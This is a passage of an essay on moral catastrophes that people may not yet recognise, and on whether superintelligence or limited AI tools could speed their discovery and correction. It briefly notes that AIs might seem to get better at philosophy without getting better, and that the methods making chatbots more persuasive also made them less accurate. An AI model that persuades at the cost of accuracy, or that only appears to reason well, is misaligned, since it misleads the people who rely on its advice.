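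Many of the remedies already exist, and many people who think they ought to give more don't. Green, an Oxfam writer, points out in the 2010 comment *What will future generations condemn us for?* that the world tolerates both mass hunger and mass obesity although there is enough food for everyone. The main obstacle here is a lack of will to act, except where war or a corrupt government keeps help from reaching people. Better evidence about which programmes work would still save lives, and a decisive argument about the duty to rescue might lead people to see giving as expected rather than generous.

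### Imprisonment

People who think imprisonment is a moral catastrophe disagree about whether there is too much of it or too little. Williams calculated from 2012 data that at least 1.5 million American prisoners would be free if the United States imprisoned people at the rate of Britain, Canada or Mexico. The number of prisoners has fallen since, but American prisons and jails still hold nearly two million people.

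A high imprisonment rate doesn't prove that a country punishes too much. The United States has far more murders per person than Britain or Canada, so it may need to lock up more people. However, Mexico has an even higher murder rate and imprisons a smaller share of its people. A country can also punish both too much and too little, by keeping minor offenders in prison for years while failing to catch many killers.

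Some of the disagreement about prison sentences is about facts, such as how much crime a longer sentence prevents. Researchers can study this by comparing places and periods with different laws, although the results take years and may not apply elsewhere. Some of the disagreement is moral, since one person may think a murderer deserves thirty years even if ten would protect the public just as well, while another sees the extra twenty as pointless cruelty. Courts also can't safely shorten many sentences without another way to supervise or treat the people they release.

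Prison conditions are a simpler question than the length of sentences. In Big Think's *We Should Be Ashamed of Our Prisons*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah calls the American system "quite appalling". Someone who favours long sentences can agree, because a victim of crime gains nothing when prisoners beat or rape each other. Governments know enough to make prisons safer, but doing so costs money and prisoners have little political power. Improving conditions therefore depends much less on further moral discovery than deciding how long sentences should be.

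### Can we tell what later generations will condemn?

In an essay that Green quotes at length, Appiah proposed three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. People have already heard the arguments against it. Its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering a moral defence. And its supporters avoid learning what might force them to face their part in it, as people who ate sugar avoided thinking about the slaves who grew it.

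Appiah's own main candidates were prisons, industrial meat production, the institutional care of the elderly, and environmental damage. His signs fit some of the five cases here better than others.

| Practice | Are the arguments already known? | Do defenders appeal to tradition or necessity? | Do people avoid looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming land animals | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Killing fish, shrimp and insects | For fish, yes; less so for the rest | Sometimes, but many deny that the animals suffer | Somewhat; most people have never wondered |
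| Using AI systems | Mainly among specialists | Rarely; most deny that there is anyone to harm | Little sign of it so far |
| Leaving the very poor to die | Yes | Sometimes, but many deny that there is a strict duty | Often |
| Imprisonment | Yes | Often for conditions; long sentences also have moral defenders | Yes |

The signs fit factory farming best, but they are not very reliable. Slaveholders in the American South wrote books of moral arguments for slavery, so the practice would have looked less suspect by Appiah's second sign than it should have. The signs can also point to acceptable practices. Libertarians have long called taxation theft, most people answer that no government could do without it, and few taxpayers think about what happens to those who refuse to pay.

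The signs also don't settle political disputes. An opponent of abortion could say that the signs fit abortion as well as they fit the practices on Appiah's list. Supporters of abortion rights would reply that they have a moral argument, that a woman should control her own body. Both sides can use the signs to predict that history will vindicate them. Even a correct prediction would show only what later people will believe, and those people could be wrong too.

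### A wrong that nobody has raised

All three signs depend on somebody having already objected to the practice. Until someone does, there are no arguments against it for people to have heard, and no critics for anyone to answer by appealing to tradition. People also can't deliberately avoid the truth about a practice unless they have some suspicion of what they would find.

Williams's example of two minds in one brain suggests what such an error might be like. The nerve fibres joining the brain's two halves would carry orders from a dominant mind to a second one.

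The idea comes partly from people whose surgeons cut these fibres to treat severe epilepsy. In experiments, when a picture is shown only to the right half of the brain, such a patient may say that they saw nothing, yet pick out the matching object with their left hand. This could mean that the operation created a second mind, that there had been two all along, or that one mind had lost access to some of its information. Few people believe that an ordinary brain contains two minds, and Williams offers the idea only as an example.

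If it were true, though, the usual ways of noticing a wrong would fail. The second mind could not run away or go on strike, as slaves sometimes did, and it could not complain, because the dominant mind would control speech. Our saying that we each feel like one person is little evidence against this, since the dominant mind would be the one saying it.

We would also lack almost everything needed to correct the wrong. We would have to detect the second mind, find out what it wanted, and improve its life without harming the first. Cutting the fibres might free it from orders, but could also leave it trapped in a body it only partly controlled. Nobody has worked out a better remedy, because hardly anybody has thought there was a problem. The search for one would have to wait until the wrong was discovered, and could take as long as the discovery did.

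## What could superintelligence add to moral discovery?

A superintelligence might notice wrongs that nobody has raised and settle centuries-old moral disputes. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) wrote that "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. How many victims this would spare depends on how much of the delay in ending a wrong comes from slow thinking.

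### Why the gain could be large

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, estimates about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

Part of his case is that if AIs can think very fast, philosophy should speed up more than sciences that depend on laboratories, because much of philosophy needs no experiments. A medical researcher has to wait for a trial to finish, but nobody has to build or measure anything to work on Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about rational choice.

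Labour would also be abundant. Huge numbers of AIs could examine one practice after another, including many that no human philosopher has had reason to consider. They could also search for better ways to get AIs to do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this search might fail, because inventing a better method may already require skill at questions whose answers nobody can check.

The rest of the case is an analogy with people, who know many things they cannot check by observation. For example, they know that stars still exist after moving permanently out of sight, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false traces of a long past. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people also know some less obvious things, such as that the best world is not simply the one with the highest average welfare. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and philosophical ability was a by-product.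 Developers could aim at that ability directly, so they should be able to produce more of it.

The analogy is good evidence that knowledge that can't be checked is possible, but weaker evidence that intelligent beings reliably acquire it. For example, Aristotle had as much of the by-product as anyone and still defended slavery.

An AI might also be unable to feel pain, and so perhaps unable to see what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs pick up human intuitions by learning from human writing, and that if this is not enough, people could build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. But an AI that picks up our intuitions may also pick up our blind spots, and people could mistreat conscious AIs on a vast scale.

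The 60 per cent is a judgement, not a calculation, and it concerns only what is possible in principle. It doesn't include the chance that anyone will build such an AI, or that people will believe it. Philosophers have not settled whether greater intelligence leads to moral truth at all.

Bentham's Bulldog is more confident in a weaker claim, that AIs will probably get closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they don't reach them. If future models resemble extremely sharp philosophers but have no new kind of insight, he thinks the world would still lose most of the value it could have had, because a near-ideal future depends on answering several very hard questions correctly. That would be a moral catastrophe in the loose sense. But finding a grave wrong of Williams's kind often doesn't require answering the hardest questions. People came to condemn slavery without agreeing on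 a theory of ethics, and a very sharp philosopher who had read everything about prisons or shrimp farms might make a lot of progress in finding the wrongs there.

### Philosophers grade AIs, which grade the next AIs

One of the essay's two methods relies on the fact that judging philosophy is easier than producing it. Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit's work is very good, though few could have written it. Human philosophers would set tests for AIs and grade the answers, and developers would use the grades to improve the AIs. If philosophers can recognise work somewhat better than their own, the process should produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that, in what Bentham's Bulldog calls an escalating ladder.

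The graders are supposed to score the quality of the reasoning and ignore whether they agree with the conclusion. He makes an exception for answers so wrong that they are evidence of faulty reasoning, such as an AI's conclusion that the Earth is flat.

That is sensible for claims about the Earth, but a true report of an unrecognised catastrophe could look just as absurd. Graders in ancient Athens might have failed an AI for calling slavery monstrous, and graders today might fail one for saying that every human skull contains a slave. One topic of his conversation with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought was how selecting against moral conclusions that humans find weird could leave AIs with mediocre values.

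Graders who ignored conclusions completely would have a different problem, because their marks would not show which conclusions to accept. Someone who gave Jeremy Bentham's reasoning a high mark would not have known from it to accept his defence of homosexuality but reject his defence of infanticide. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian might be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. In that case, climbing the ladder would produce increasingly skilful AIs that never agreed.

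Philosophers disagree about what counts as skill in philosophy. A commenter on *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, imagines asking an AI how to know whether something is true. One answer, in the style of Jacques Derrida, is about the instability of language, and another recommends evidence and logic. Philosophers from each tradition would dismiss the other's answer as bad philosophy. Whoever does the first round of grading therefore strongly influences the rounds that build on it.

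Mistakes could also build up. Suppose each generation of graders has a 90 per cent chance of rewarding better philosophy rather than philosophy that merely sounds better. The chance that ten generations all get it right is about 35 per cent. Later graders might catch an earlier mistake, which would improve the odds, but they would also have learned from the graders who made it. Moorhouse doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

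Dai raises a further doubt in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, judging them, and gradually changing how one does both. He thinks an AI might learn to judge ideas fairly well, but it would have few examples of new philosophical ideas to learn from, and the gradual changes happen inside philosophers' heads, where training data can't capture them. Training an AI with successive graders would mainly improve its ability to judge ideas.

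Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition* is already a small test of the lowest rung. It invited essays written mainly by AI, with David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other philosophers as judges. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January. They should show how good leading philosophers find the best essays, though a prize won't establish that an essay's conclusion is true.

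### Testing AIs on questions with known answers

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that the most promising method may be one devised by the researcher Carl Shulman. It has four steps:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, for example, while another prefers simple general principles.
2. They test all of them on questions whose answers people can check, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
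3. They find out which ways of reasoning gave the most accurate answers.
4. They put moral questions to the AIs that did best, and perhaps combine the answers so that no single AI's quirks decide the outcome.

The assumption is that good habits of reasoning carry over from one subject to another, and some surely do. Wishful thinking, for example, distorts both forecasts and moral judgements. If an AI had made thousands of accurate forecasts, many of them unwelcome to the people who asked, its views on factory farming would deserve consideration that the views of someone who enjoys eating meat might not.

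Other habits may not carry over to ethics. Simple theories have done very well in physics, so the tests might favour AIs that prefer simple theories. Those AIs might then prefer a morality with a single principle, such as utilitarianism, for a reason unrelated to whether it is true.

Two AIs could also reason equally well from different starting points. Both might predict exactly how an injured shrimp will behave, and so get the same score, while one thinks the shrimp's pain matters and the other thinks it doesn't. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reaching the right answer in morality may depend on starting with the right intuition. He hopes that training would at least remove common biases, such as the human tendency to neglect scale when a problem is too big to picture. This could help a great deal when an AI considers trillions of shrimp, but only if it already thinks that one shrimp matters.

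Both methods treat agreement between different AIs as a sign of truth. Agreement is good evidence when the AIs would make different mistakes, but they will probably have learned from mostly the same human writing. When a commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building many models of philosophy and checking that they agree, Dai replied that all of them might fail on a whole class of problems. Nobody would test for this, because nobody would know the class existed. A wrong that no human has written about could easily fall into such a class.

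### Checking a moral conclusion

In mathematics, people can rely on an argument that no human could have found, however strange it is, because a program called a proof checker can test whether every step follows from the ones before. Proof checkers have confirmed several of AI's recent results.

A program could check the logic of some moral arguments, but nobody disputes that part. For example, Rachels argues that factory farming causes enormous suffering and that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify it. If both claims are true, factory farming is wrong, and a computer could instantly confirm that the conclusion follows. People who reject the conclusion reject one of the claims, usually by denying that an animal's suffering matters that much, and no program can test whether they are right.

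Some other subjects are hard to check only for now. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that nobody can yet grade a forecast about the distant future, but researchers can grade shorter forecasts by the same forecaster. Moral views never get this kind of feedback. Researchers can observe which moral views people come to agree on, but that doesn't settle whether those views are right.

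Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, expects that advanced AIs will eventually be capable of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He worries more about whether they will actually do that kind of philosophy. Without a check, people would find it hard to tell whether they were doing so.

Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can change its answer after giving it. The computer may settle on the right answer, but someone watching can't know that the answer is final. So a superintelligence might find the moral truth about some practice in an afternoon, while people might need decades to become confident that it had.

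*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics and computer science. If he is right, AI may be able to automate philosophy as it automates those fields. But even if philosophy is a science, it still lacks a proof checker, and the doubt about premises remains.

Moral beliefs can be partly checked, and a superintelligence could do this far more thoroughly than people do. It could look for contradictions between what a society believes about one group and what it believes about another. It could also list the factual claims each practice depends on and find the false ones. Even if nobody could confirm its final moral conclusions, people could check many of the contradictions and factual errors it found.

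### Which stage would go faster?

Superintelligence would speed up moral recognition most where it depends on thinking alone. But most of the practices people now suspect are wrong also raise factual questions, which can take time to answer. A superintelligence could design better studies of shrimp and learn more from each result, but it would still have to wait for the animals to respond. It would also need to hear from those affected, if Anderson is right that comfortable people reasoning alone tend to misjudge them.

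However fast a superintelligence thinks, the slower stages of moral change limit how soon a wrong can end. In an invented example, a wrong takes 100 years to end: 30 years of arguing about it, 20 of collecting evidence, 30 of persuading people and 20 of changing the practice. If a superintelligence did all the arguing in a day and nothing else changed, the wrong would still last about 70 years. Halving the other three stages as well would reduce that to about 35.

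For wrongs that people already recognise, a superintelligence might therefore help most with correction. It might invent a better meat substitute, for example, or a way for trawlers to kill fish painlessly. Such inventions need factories and ships, so they would take longer to produce than an argument, but shoppers might buy the substitute without accepting any moral claim.

When there is no painless remedy, the victims have to wait until enough people accept that the practice is wrong. If an AI's reasons were too long or unfamiliar to follow, people could accept its conclusion only on trust.

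### Taking a machine's word for it

Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever take someone's word on a moral question. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers someone who wonders whether eating meat is permissible. Nobody would object if she asked a friend whether animals can suffer and believed the answer. It seems odder for her to ask whether eating meat is wrong and believe the answer only because the friend gave it.

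Hills explains this by separating moral knowledge from moral understanding. The listener might come to know from her friend that eating meat is wrong, but to understand why, she would need to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in similar cases. People develop these abilities through practice, as they do when learning to ride a bicycle, so being told the answer doesn't usually provide them. Hills also thinks an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because somebody told him to, he acts rightly, but his act lacks moral worth.

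Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that relying on others is no more of a problem in morality than elsewhere. As Hills summarises the argument, the examples of people doing so seem odd for other reasons. An adult who has to ask whether killing innocent people is wrong is alarming because they don't already know, but asking is a good way to find out. Other people may ask because they want to avoid responsibility. On a controversial question like whether to eat meat, it is hard to find anyone reliable to ask.

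The philosopher Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who is firmly opposed to sexism but bad at noticing it. When women tell him that certain men are sexist, he can't see what they see, but Jones thinks he should believe them. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, so this shortcoming is no reason to disregard a source known to be reliable. Hills accepts something close to this. Just as people who can't stop at one glass of wine should not try to drink moderately, some people with poor moral judgement do better to follow advice.

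If the aim is to reduce the harm caused by delay, the critics have the stronger argument. A caged hen gains nothing from the moral worth of the shopper's motives, and requiring everyone to understand the verdict before acting on it would keep her caged for longer. But Sliwa's defence is less helpful for an unrecognised catastrophe, because most of society would dispute the verdict. People would need a good reason to think the AI is reliable on questions where they can't check its answers.

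Understanding why something is wrong also has practical uses. Somebody who knows only that an AI has condemned beef might switch to chicken and cause more suffering. People may also not be motivated by a verdict alone. The philosopher Robert Howell argues that a person who accepts on trust that they should help the needy may lack the feelings that normally go with that belief. Hearing the reasons isn't always enough either, since many of the California students went on buying meat afterward.

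A superintelligence could try to explain its moral conclusions. Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that testimony can produce understanding when speaker and listener work on the matter together, and a superintelligence could do this with millions of people at once. It would still have to go at each listener's pace, and some arguments may be too difficult for any of them to understand.

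### Would people believe it?

Experiments suggest that people say they are wary of AI moral advice but then take it. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with more than 2,600 participants, who trusted human advisers more than AI ones even when the advice was the same. They were especially wary of AIs that recommended harming some people for the greater good. This wariness could be an obstacle if the hidden wrong can be found only by adding up the harms and benefits.

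In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether advice changes people's minds about everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. In the first of three studies, participants read advice written by a language model but attributed to either an AI or a human philosopher. They rated the human as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by both. In the second, participants used a real language model that had earlier given them either sensible or irrelevant advice. The quality of that earlier advice made no difference to how much the model persuaded them.

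The third study varied the reasons given with the advice and found that good reasons made it no more persuasive than no reasons, while obviously absurd ones may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI one answer at a time, as long as the answer seems good enough. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) describes a separate study with a similar conclusion.

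This could make people quick to adopt advice, whether it is good or bad. Giving up meat or closing prisons is also very different from resolving small everyday dilemmas, because people have much more to lose and companies would pay for arguments on the other side. And if a superintelligence's true reasons struck people as absurd, stating those reasons might do more harm than giving none.

### Leaving the questions to better minds

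In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that philosophers could leave some of the eternal questions to more competent successors and work in the meantime on making sure there will be such successors. He reasoned that the value of a discovery is only what people gain by having it earlier than they otherwise would. Having an answer slightly sooner can be immensely valuable, but mostly when someone uses it straight away.

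By that standard, a moral discovery that nobody acts on, like the one in Bentham's unpublished essay, is worth little, while one that ended a catastrophe a year early would be worth all the harm it prevented in that year. So the advice to postpone moral questions suits some much better than others. People can wait to decide how to settle the galaxy, since nobody is suffering from the lack of an answer. But if shrimp can suffer, hundreds of billions more will die painfully on farms for each year that people put off asking whether they can.

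The successors might also be less competent at philosophy than at everything else, as Dai has warned for several years. Developers train AI with enormous amounts of data or with feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy has little of either. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, a superintelligence could transform medicine and engineering long before it helped much with moral discovery.

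Dai would rather pause AI development and use the time to work on this. He also worries that AIs might seem to improve at philosophy without really improving, or without improving enough. When he raised this worry in 2024, almost nobody trusted AIs with philosophy, but many people might once the answers sounded good, and it could then be hard to change their minds.

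## How far could people get with AI tools alone?

A society that decided not to build the more competent successors Bostrom had in mind could still use a lot of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) judges AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), their generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and their intelligence (how well they do them). He calls a system that matches the best humans on all three artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wants governments to stop anyone from building AGI or anything beyond it, mainly by capping the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. He thinks humanity might still choose to build superintelligence one day, once people know how to do so safely.

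### What Aguirre would allow

Aguirre describes the permitted systems in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay Keep The Future Human. The least worrying have only one of the three properties. AlphaGo, for example, is superhuman at the board game Go but can do nothing else, and an auction bot acts by itself but can only place bids. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would allow them under careful management. One example is an "oracle" that answers hard questions on many subjects but takes no action. He would also let people link several systems together, provided that none came close to AGI alone and that people could follow what the combined system was doing.

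Aguirre takes control to mean that people make the important decisions. When a system acts on its own, its developers should be able to state how likely it is to fail and justify that estimate, as engineers do in other fields where failures kill people.

Aguirre thinks AI tools could provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". Medicine already has biologists and chemists who could work much faster with better tools, so it doesn't need a data centre full of artificial ones. Cures for all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but he thinks waiting is much safer than rushing. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that nothing inherent in AI forces it to replace people. They think research leans towards replacement partly because of money and partly because of the culture of computer science. If they are right, companies could build more tools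 and fewer replacements, though the tools might still achieve less.

The medical example depends on a large profession that is ready to use better tools. Very few people study whether shrimp can suffer, and nobody studies a wrong that no one has thought of. Tools that only speed up the work of existing experts would help most with wrongs that somebody already suspects.

### Would today's best systems count as tools?

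AI has changed a lot since Aguirre drew his line in March 2025. Leading models struggled with arithmetic three years before this summer's world congress of mathematicians, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites work on this problem as one of AI's "significant autonomous contributions" to mathematics.

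In October, OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent of the problems these results address are fully solved and another 27 per cent are solved in special cases. They also report that 42 per cent of the results come with a complete machine-checked proof. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the results. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the leading AI systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, and writes that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens in a few months.

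People took part in these discoveries to very different degrees. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the company's Claude models, apparently using them as a mathematician would use a tool. But according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost all of the 372 results came from a single AI agent following a single prompt.

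It is unclear whether that agent would be legal under Aguirre's proposal. He would permit general systems at a human level, and superhuman systems in a narrow field. A general system that is superhuman at mathematics and ordinary at other things falls between the two. A defender could call it an oracle, since it spent three hours on a question somebody had set and returned a proof people could check before relying on it. But someone could probably get the same model to spend three hours attacking a bank's computers. Whether it is a tool then depends on what people let it do, so a law would have to restrict how people run AI systems as well as which ones they build.

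In 2025, Aguirre thought AI tools were probably manageable at least while they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of that time, which could not have solved most of these problems. His more recent work suggests a stricter position. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), which discusses his essay series *A Better Path for AI*, he argues for "purpose-built" tools with limits on who may use them.

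Under the strict version of the proposal, a society that relied on AI tools would have to give up abilities that AI already has. It would lose whatever today's models could have discovered, as well as whatever a superintelligence might add. If people could keep today's models and use them to answer questions, they would lose much less. So nobody can say how much the proposal would slow moral discovery without knowing exactly where governments would draw the line. Even the strict version, however, would clearly allow much of what AI could do for moral discovery.

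### Searching for what others have missed

Reformers often have to start again because earlier critics have disappeared from view, as the Germantown protesters and Bentham did. In *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, Himmelreich and Meyer describe PhilLit, a free program that uses Claude to survey what philosophers have written on any topic. It searches academic databases, writes an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words and checks the details of every reference. It deletes any detail it can't confirm, so a reference may lack a volume number but shouldn't have an invented one. A survey costs $9 to $13 on average for people without a subscription.

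Himmelreich and Meyer said they didn't yet know how good PhilLit's surveys were. They were still planning two studies in which philosophers would judge surveys of topics they know well. PhilLit also searches only academic sources. That is enough for most scholars, but it means PhilLit would miss a petition in a vault or a pamphlet by a farm worker.

In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros propose more ambitious tools, though they say they don't mean superintelligence. One tool would imitate a philosopher's opponents. Others would translate arguments into formal logic or work out what follows from hundreds of claims at once. They think such tools could affect philosophy about as much as the invention of writing did. They wrote when GPT-4 was new, and they argue for their view without presenting any experiments.

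The most useful of these tools for finding wrongs would show how beliefs relate to each other. People could enter what they believe about dogs and about pigs, and ask where those beliefs conflict. A tool like this might have caught Condorcet's inconsistency over women and slaves. Noichl, in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, doubts that language models like those of the time could write interesting philosophy on their own, but considers them good enough to map what philosophers have already said.

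Imitating opponents well may be harder. Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI* describes ChatGPT's prediction that philosophers would react to PhilLit with curiosity, cautious optimism and scepticism. All three appeared in the comments, but the same prediction would fit almost any new tool.

### Proving that principles conflict

Computers can settle whether some moral principles are consistent, because consistency is a matter of logic. One example concerns population size, which matters to anyone who thinks failing to create good lives can be a moral catastrophe. Imagine a million people whose welfare is 100 on some scale.

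1. Add another million people with a welfare of 40, whose lives are worth living, without affecting the first million. Many people would say that this doesn't make the world worse.
2. Now bring everyone to 75. The average rises from 70 to 75 and the inequality disappears, so many people would call this an improvement.
3. Repeat both steps in the same proportions. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a quarter.

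After 16 rounds there are more than 65 billion people with a welfare of about 1. Anyone who accepted every step and thinks "better than" carries through a chain of comparisons has to say this world is better than the original. Most people find that very hard to believe. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this kind of argument famous, and Gustaf Arrhenius later proved more general results about which principles are inconsistent with each other. Such a proof shows that people must give up at least one of the principles, but it leaves them to decide which.

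Programs can also look for these conflicts. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2011) examined 20 principles for ranking sets of options based only on how someone ranks the individual options. It used a standard program that checks whether a list of logical conditions can all be satisfied at once, and found 84 combinations of principles that contradict each other, including some that nobody had noticed. This narrow tool was available fifteen years ago, and no version of Aguirre's proposal would forbid it.

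The hard part is choosing principles that people care about, since we would learn nothing from contradictions between principles that nobody holds. People also have to understand the results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers, if they come to understand them. A proof about ethics would also have to convince people outside the field, such as voters and farmers.

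### Listening to animals

For shrimp and insects, people mainly lack evidence about whether the animals can suffer. Work on pigs gives some idea of what AI could contribute. In *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter*, Elodie Briefer and colleagues (2022) labelled 7,414 calls from 411 pigs by situation, counting suckling and reunions as good for the pig, and castration, fights and waiting in the slaughterhouse as bad. A neural network learned to tell good from bad by sound alone, with about 92 per cent accuracy. A farmer could use such a system to notice distress early.

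But the researchers had to supply the labels. The network learned how pigs sound in situations that people had already judged to be bad, so it could not have discovered that pigs suffer. A similar system for shrimp would need agreed examples of shrimp in pain, which researchers don't have.

AI could still speed up the experiments that might settle whether shrimp feel pain. Programs can already track animals' movements on video, so researchers could compare thousands of injured shrimp with and without painkillers instead of watching a few dozen. But more data of this kind would not convince people who think that pain requires a cortex.

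### Persuading people

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI that would help people think about moral questions without giving them verdicts. It would ask users what they believe and why, and point out contradictions and factual mistakes. Users would then understand the reasons for their conclusions, unlike people who merely accept an AI's word. Lara and Deckers did not test the design. This kind of questioning also works best on people whose beliefs conflict, and many American slaveholders could have answered quite consistently because their false beliefs about Africans made slavery look acceptable.

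AI may be better at correcting such false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024) reports a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed it with a language model that answered their particular reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. But these people had agreed to the conversation, and most of them would have lost little by changing their minds, unlike a slaveholder, who would have lost a fortune.

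People defending a harmful practice can use the same AI tools. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Other tools help groups find common ground. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted joint statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one with the best predicted ranking across the group. The members then criticised this statement and the system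 revised it. They preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. Language models have become far more capable since then.

Local governments have tried AI on a larger scale. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Warren County, Kentucky, proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them. AI from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped summarise the results. No official could easily have read all those ideas, so AI may let many more people take part in such discussions.

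However, people can agree on something terrible. A group of Roman slaveholders could have used the Habermas Machine to write a balanced and popular statement in favour of slavery. The slaves would not have been in the group, just as pigs are not in ours. Anderson's objection to comfortable people reasoning among themselves still applies when an AI mediates the discussion. An AI could speak for those who are missing, but somebody would have to decide what it should say.

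### Inventing a way out

Narrow tools have already helped to correct one wrong. The egg industry kills billions of male chicks a year soon after they hatch, because they don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. In 2019 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the economic benefit did not in itself justify the killing, but let hatcheries continue until they had a practical way to tell a chick's sex inside the egg. Companies developed machines that do this, some of which use AI to classify scans of the eggs. Germany banned the killing from 2022.

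The court had already accepted that killing the chicks was hard to justify, but ending the practice depended on an invention. The remedy was incomplete, because some hatching moved to countries that still allowed the killing.

A good substitute for meat would spare far more animals, but it is much harder to make. The Chilean company NotCo uses machine learning to choose plant ingredients that imitate animal products. AlphaFold, a narrow system that has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, could help researchers design better ingredients. But nobody has used AI to make a substitute that beats ordinary chicken on both price and taste. The task doesn't seem to require AGI, although a superintelligence might solve it years sooner.

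Tools would do less for prisoners, because an invention can't supply the political will to pay for safer prisons.

### What if people stop practising?

Some philosophers object to using AI in their research at all. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman argues that philosophers have disagreed about every significant question for millennia and will never accumulate a "pile of truths", so it makes no sense to want AI to pile them up faster. Kaufman adds that questions about beauty, obligation and virtue involve human feelings, which AI lacks. Kaufman also argues that philosophers who work alone with a chatbot give up the conversation with colleagues that is essential to their subject.

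One commenter replied that philosophers used to argue about whether matter is made of atoms, and that the rejection of slavery looks like an irreversible addition to settled knowledge. Another answered that a moral consensus can reverse quickly. Both may be right, since a society can forget something true. Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers mostly learn which arguments fail and why. They do this largely by trying one objection after another, which AI could do very well.

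In a similar dispute about PhilLit, Alexei Kazakov asked why anyone who loves philosophy would hand over the reading, when no musician would want a machine to listen to music for them. David Wallace replied that this complaint would sound strange from a cancer researcher, because people want cancer research to produce cures, not happier researchers. He thinks philosophers should judge AI by its results if they aim to increase human understanding. For the victims of a moral catastrophe, moral philosophy is much more like cancer research than like music.

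Another commenter thought that Wallace's contrast was false, because people can't increase human understanding without becoming more intellectually virtuous themselves. If so, relying on AI could eventually make the results worse too. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued similarly in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that people acquire the skill of moral judgement through practice, so they may lose it if machines handle the situations in which they would have practised.

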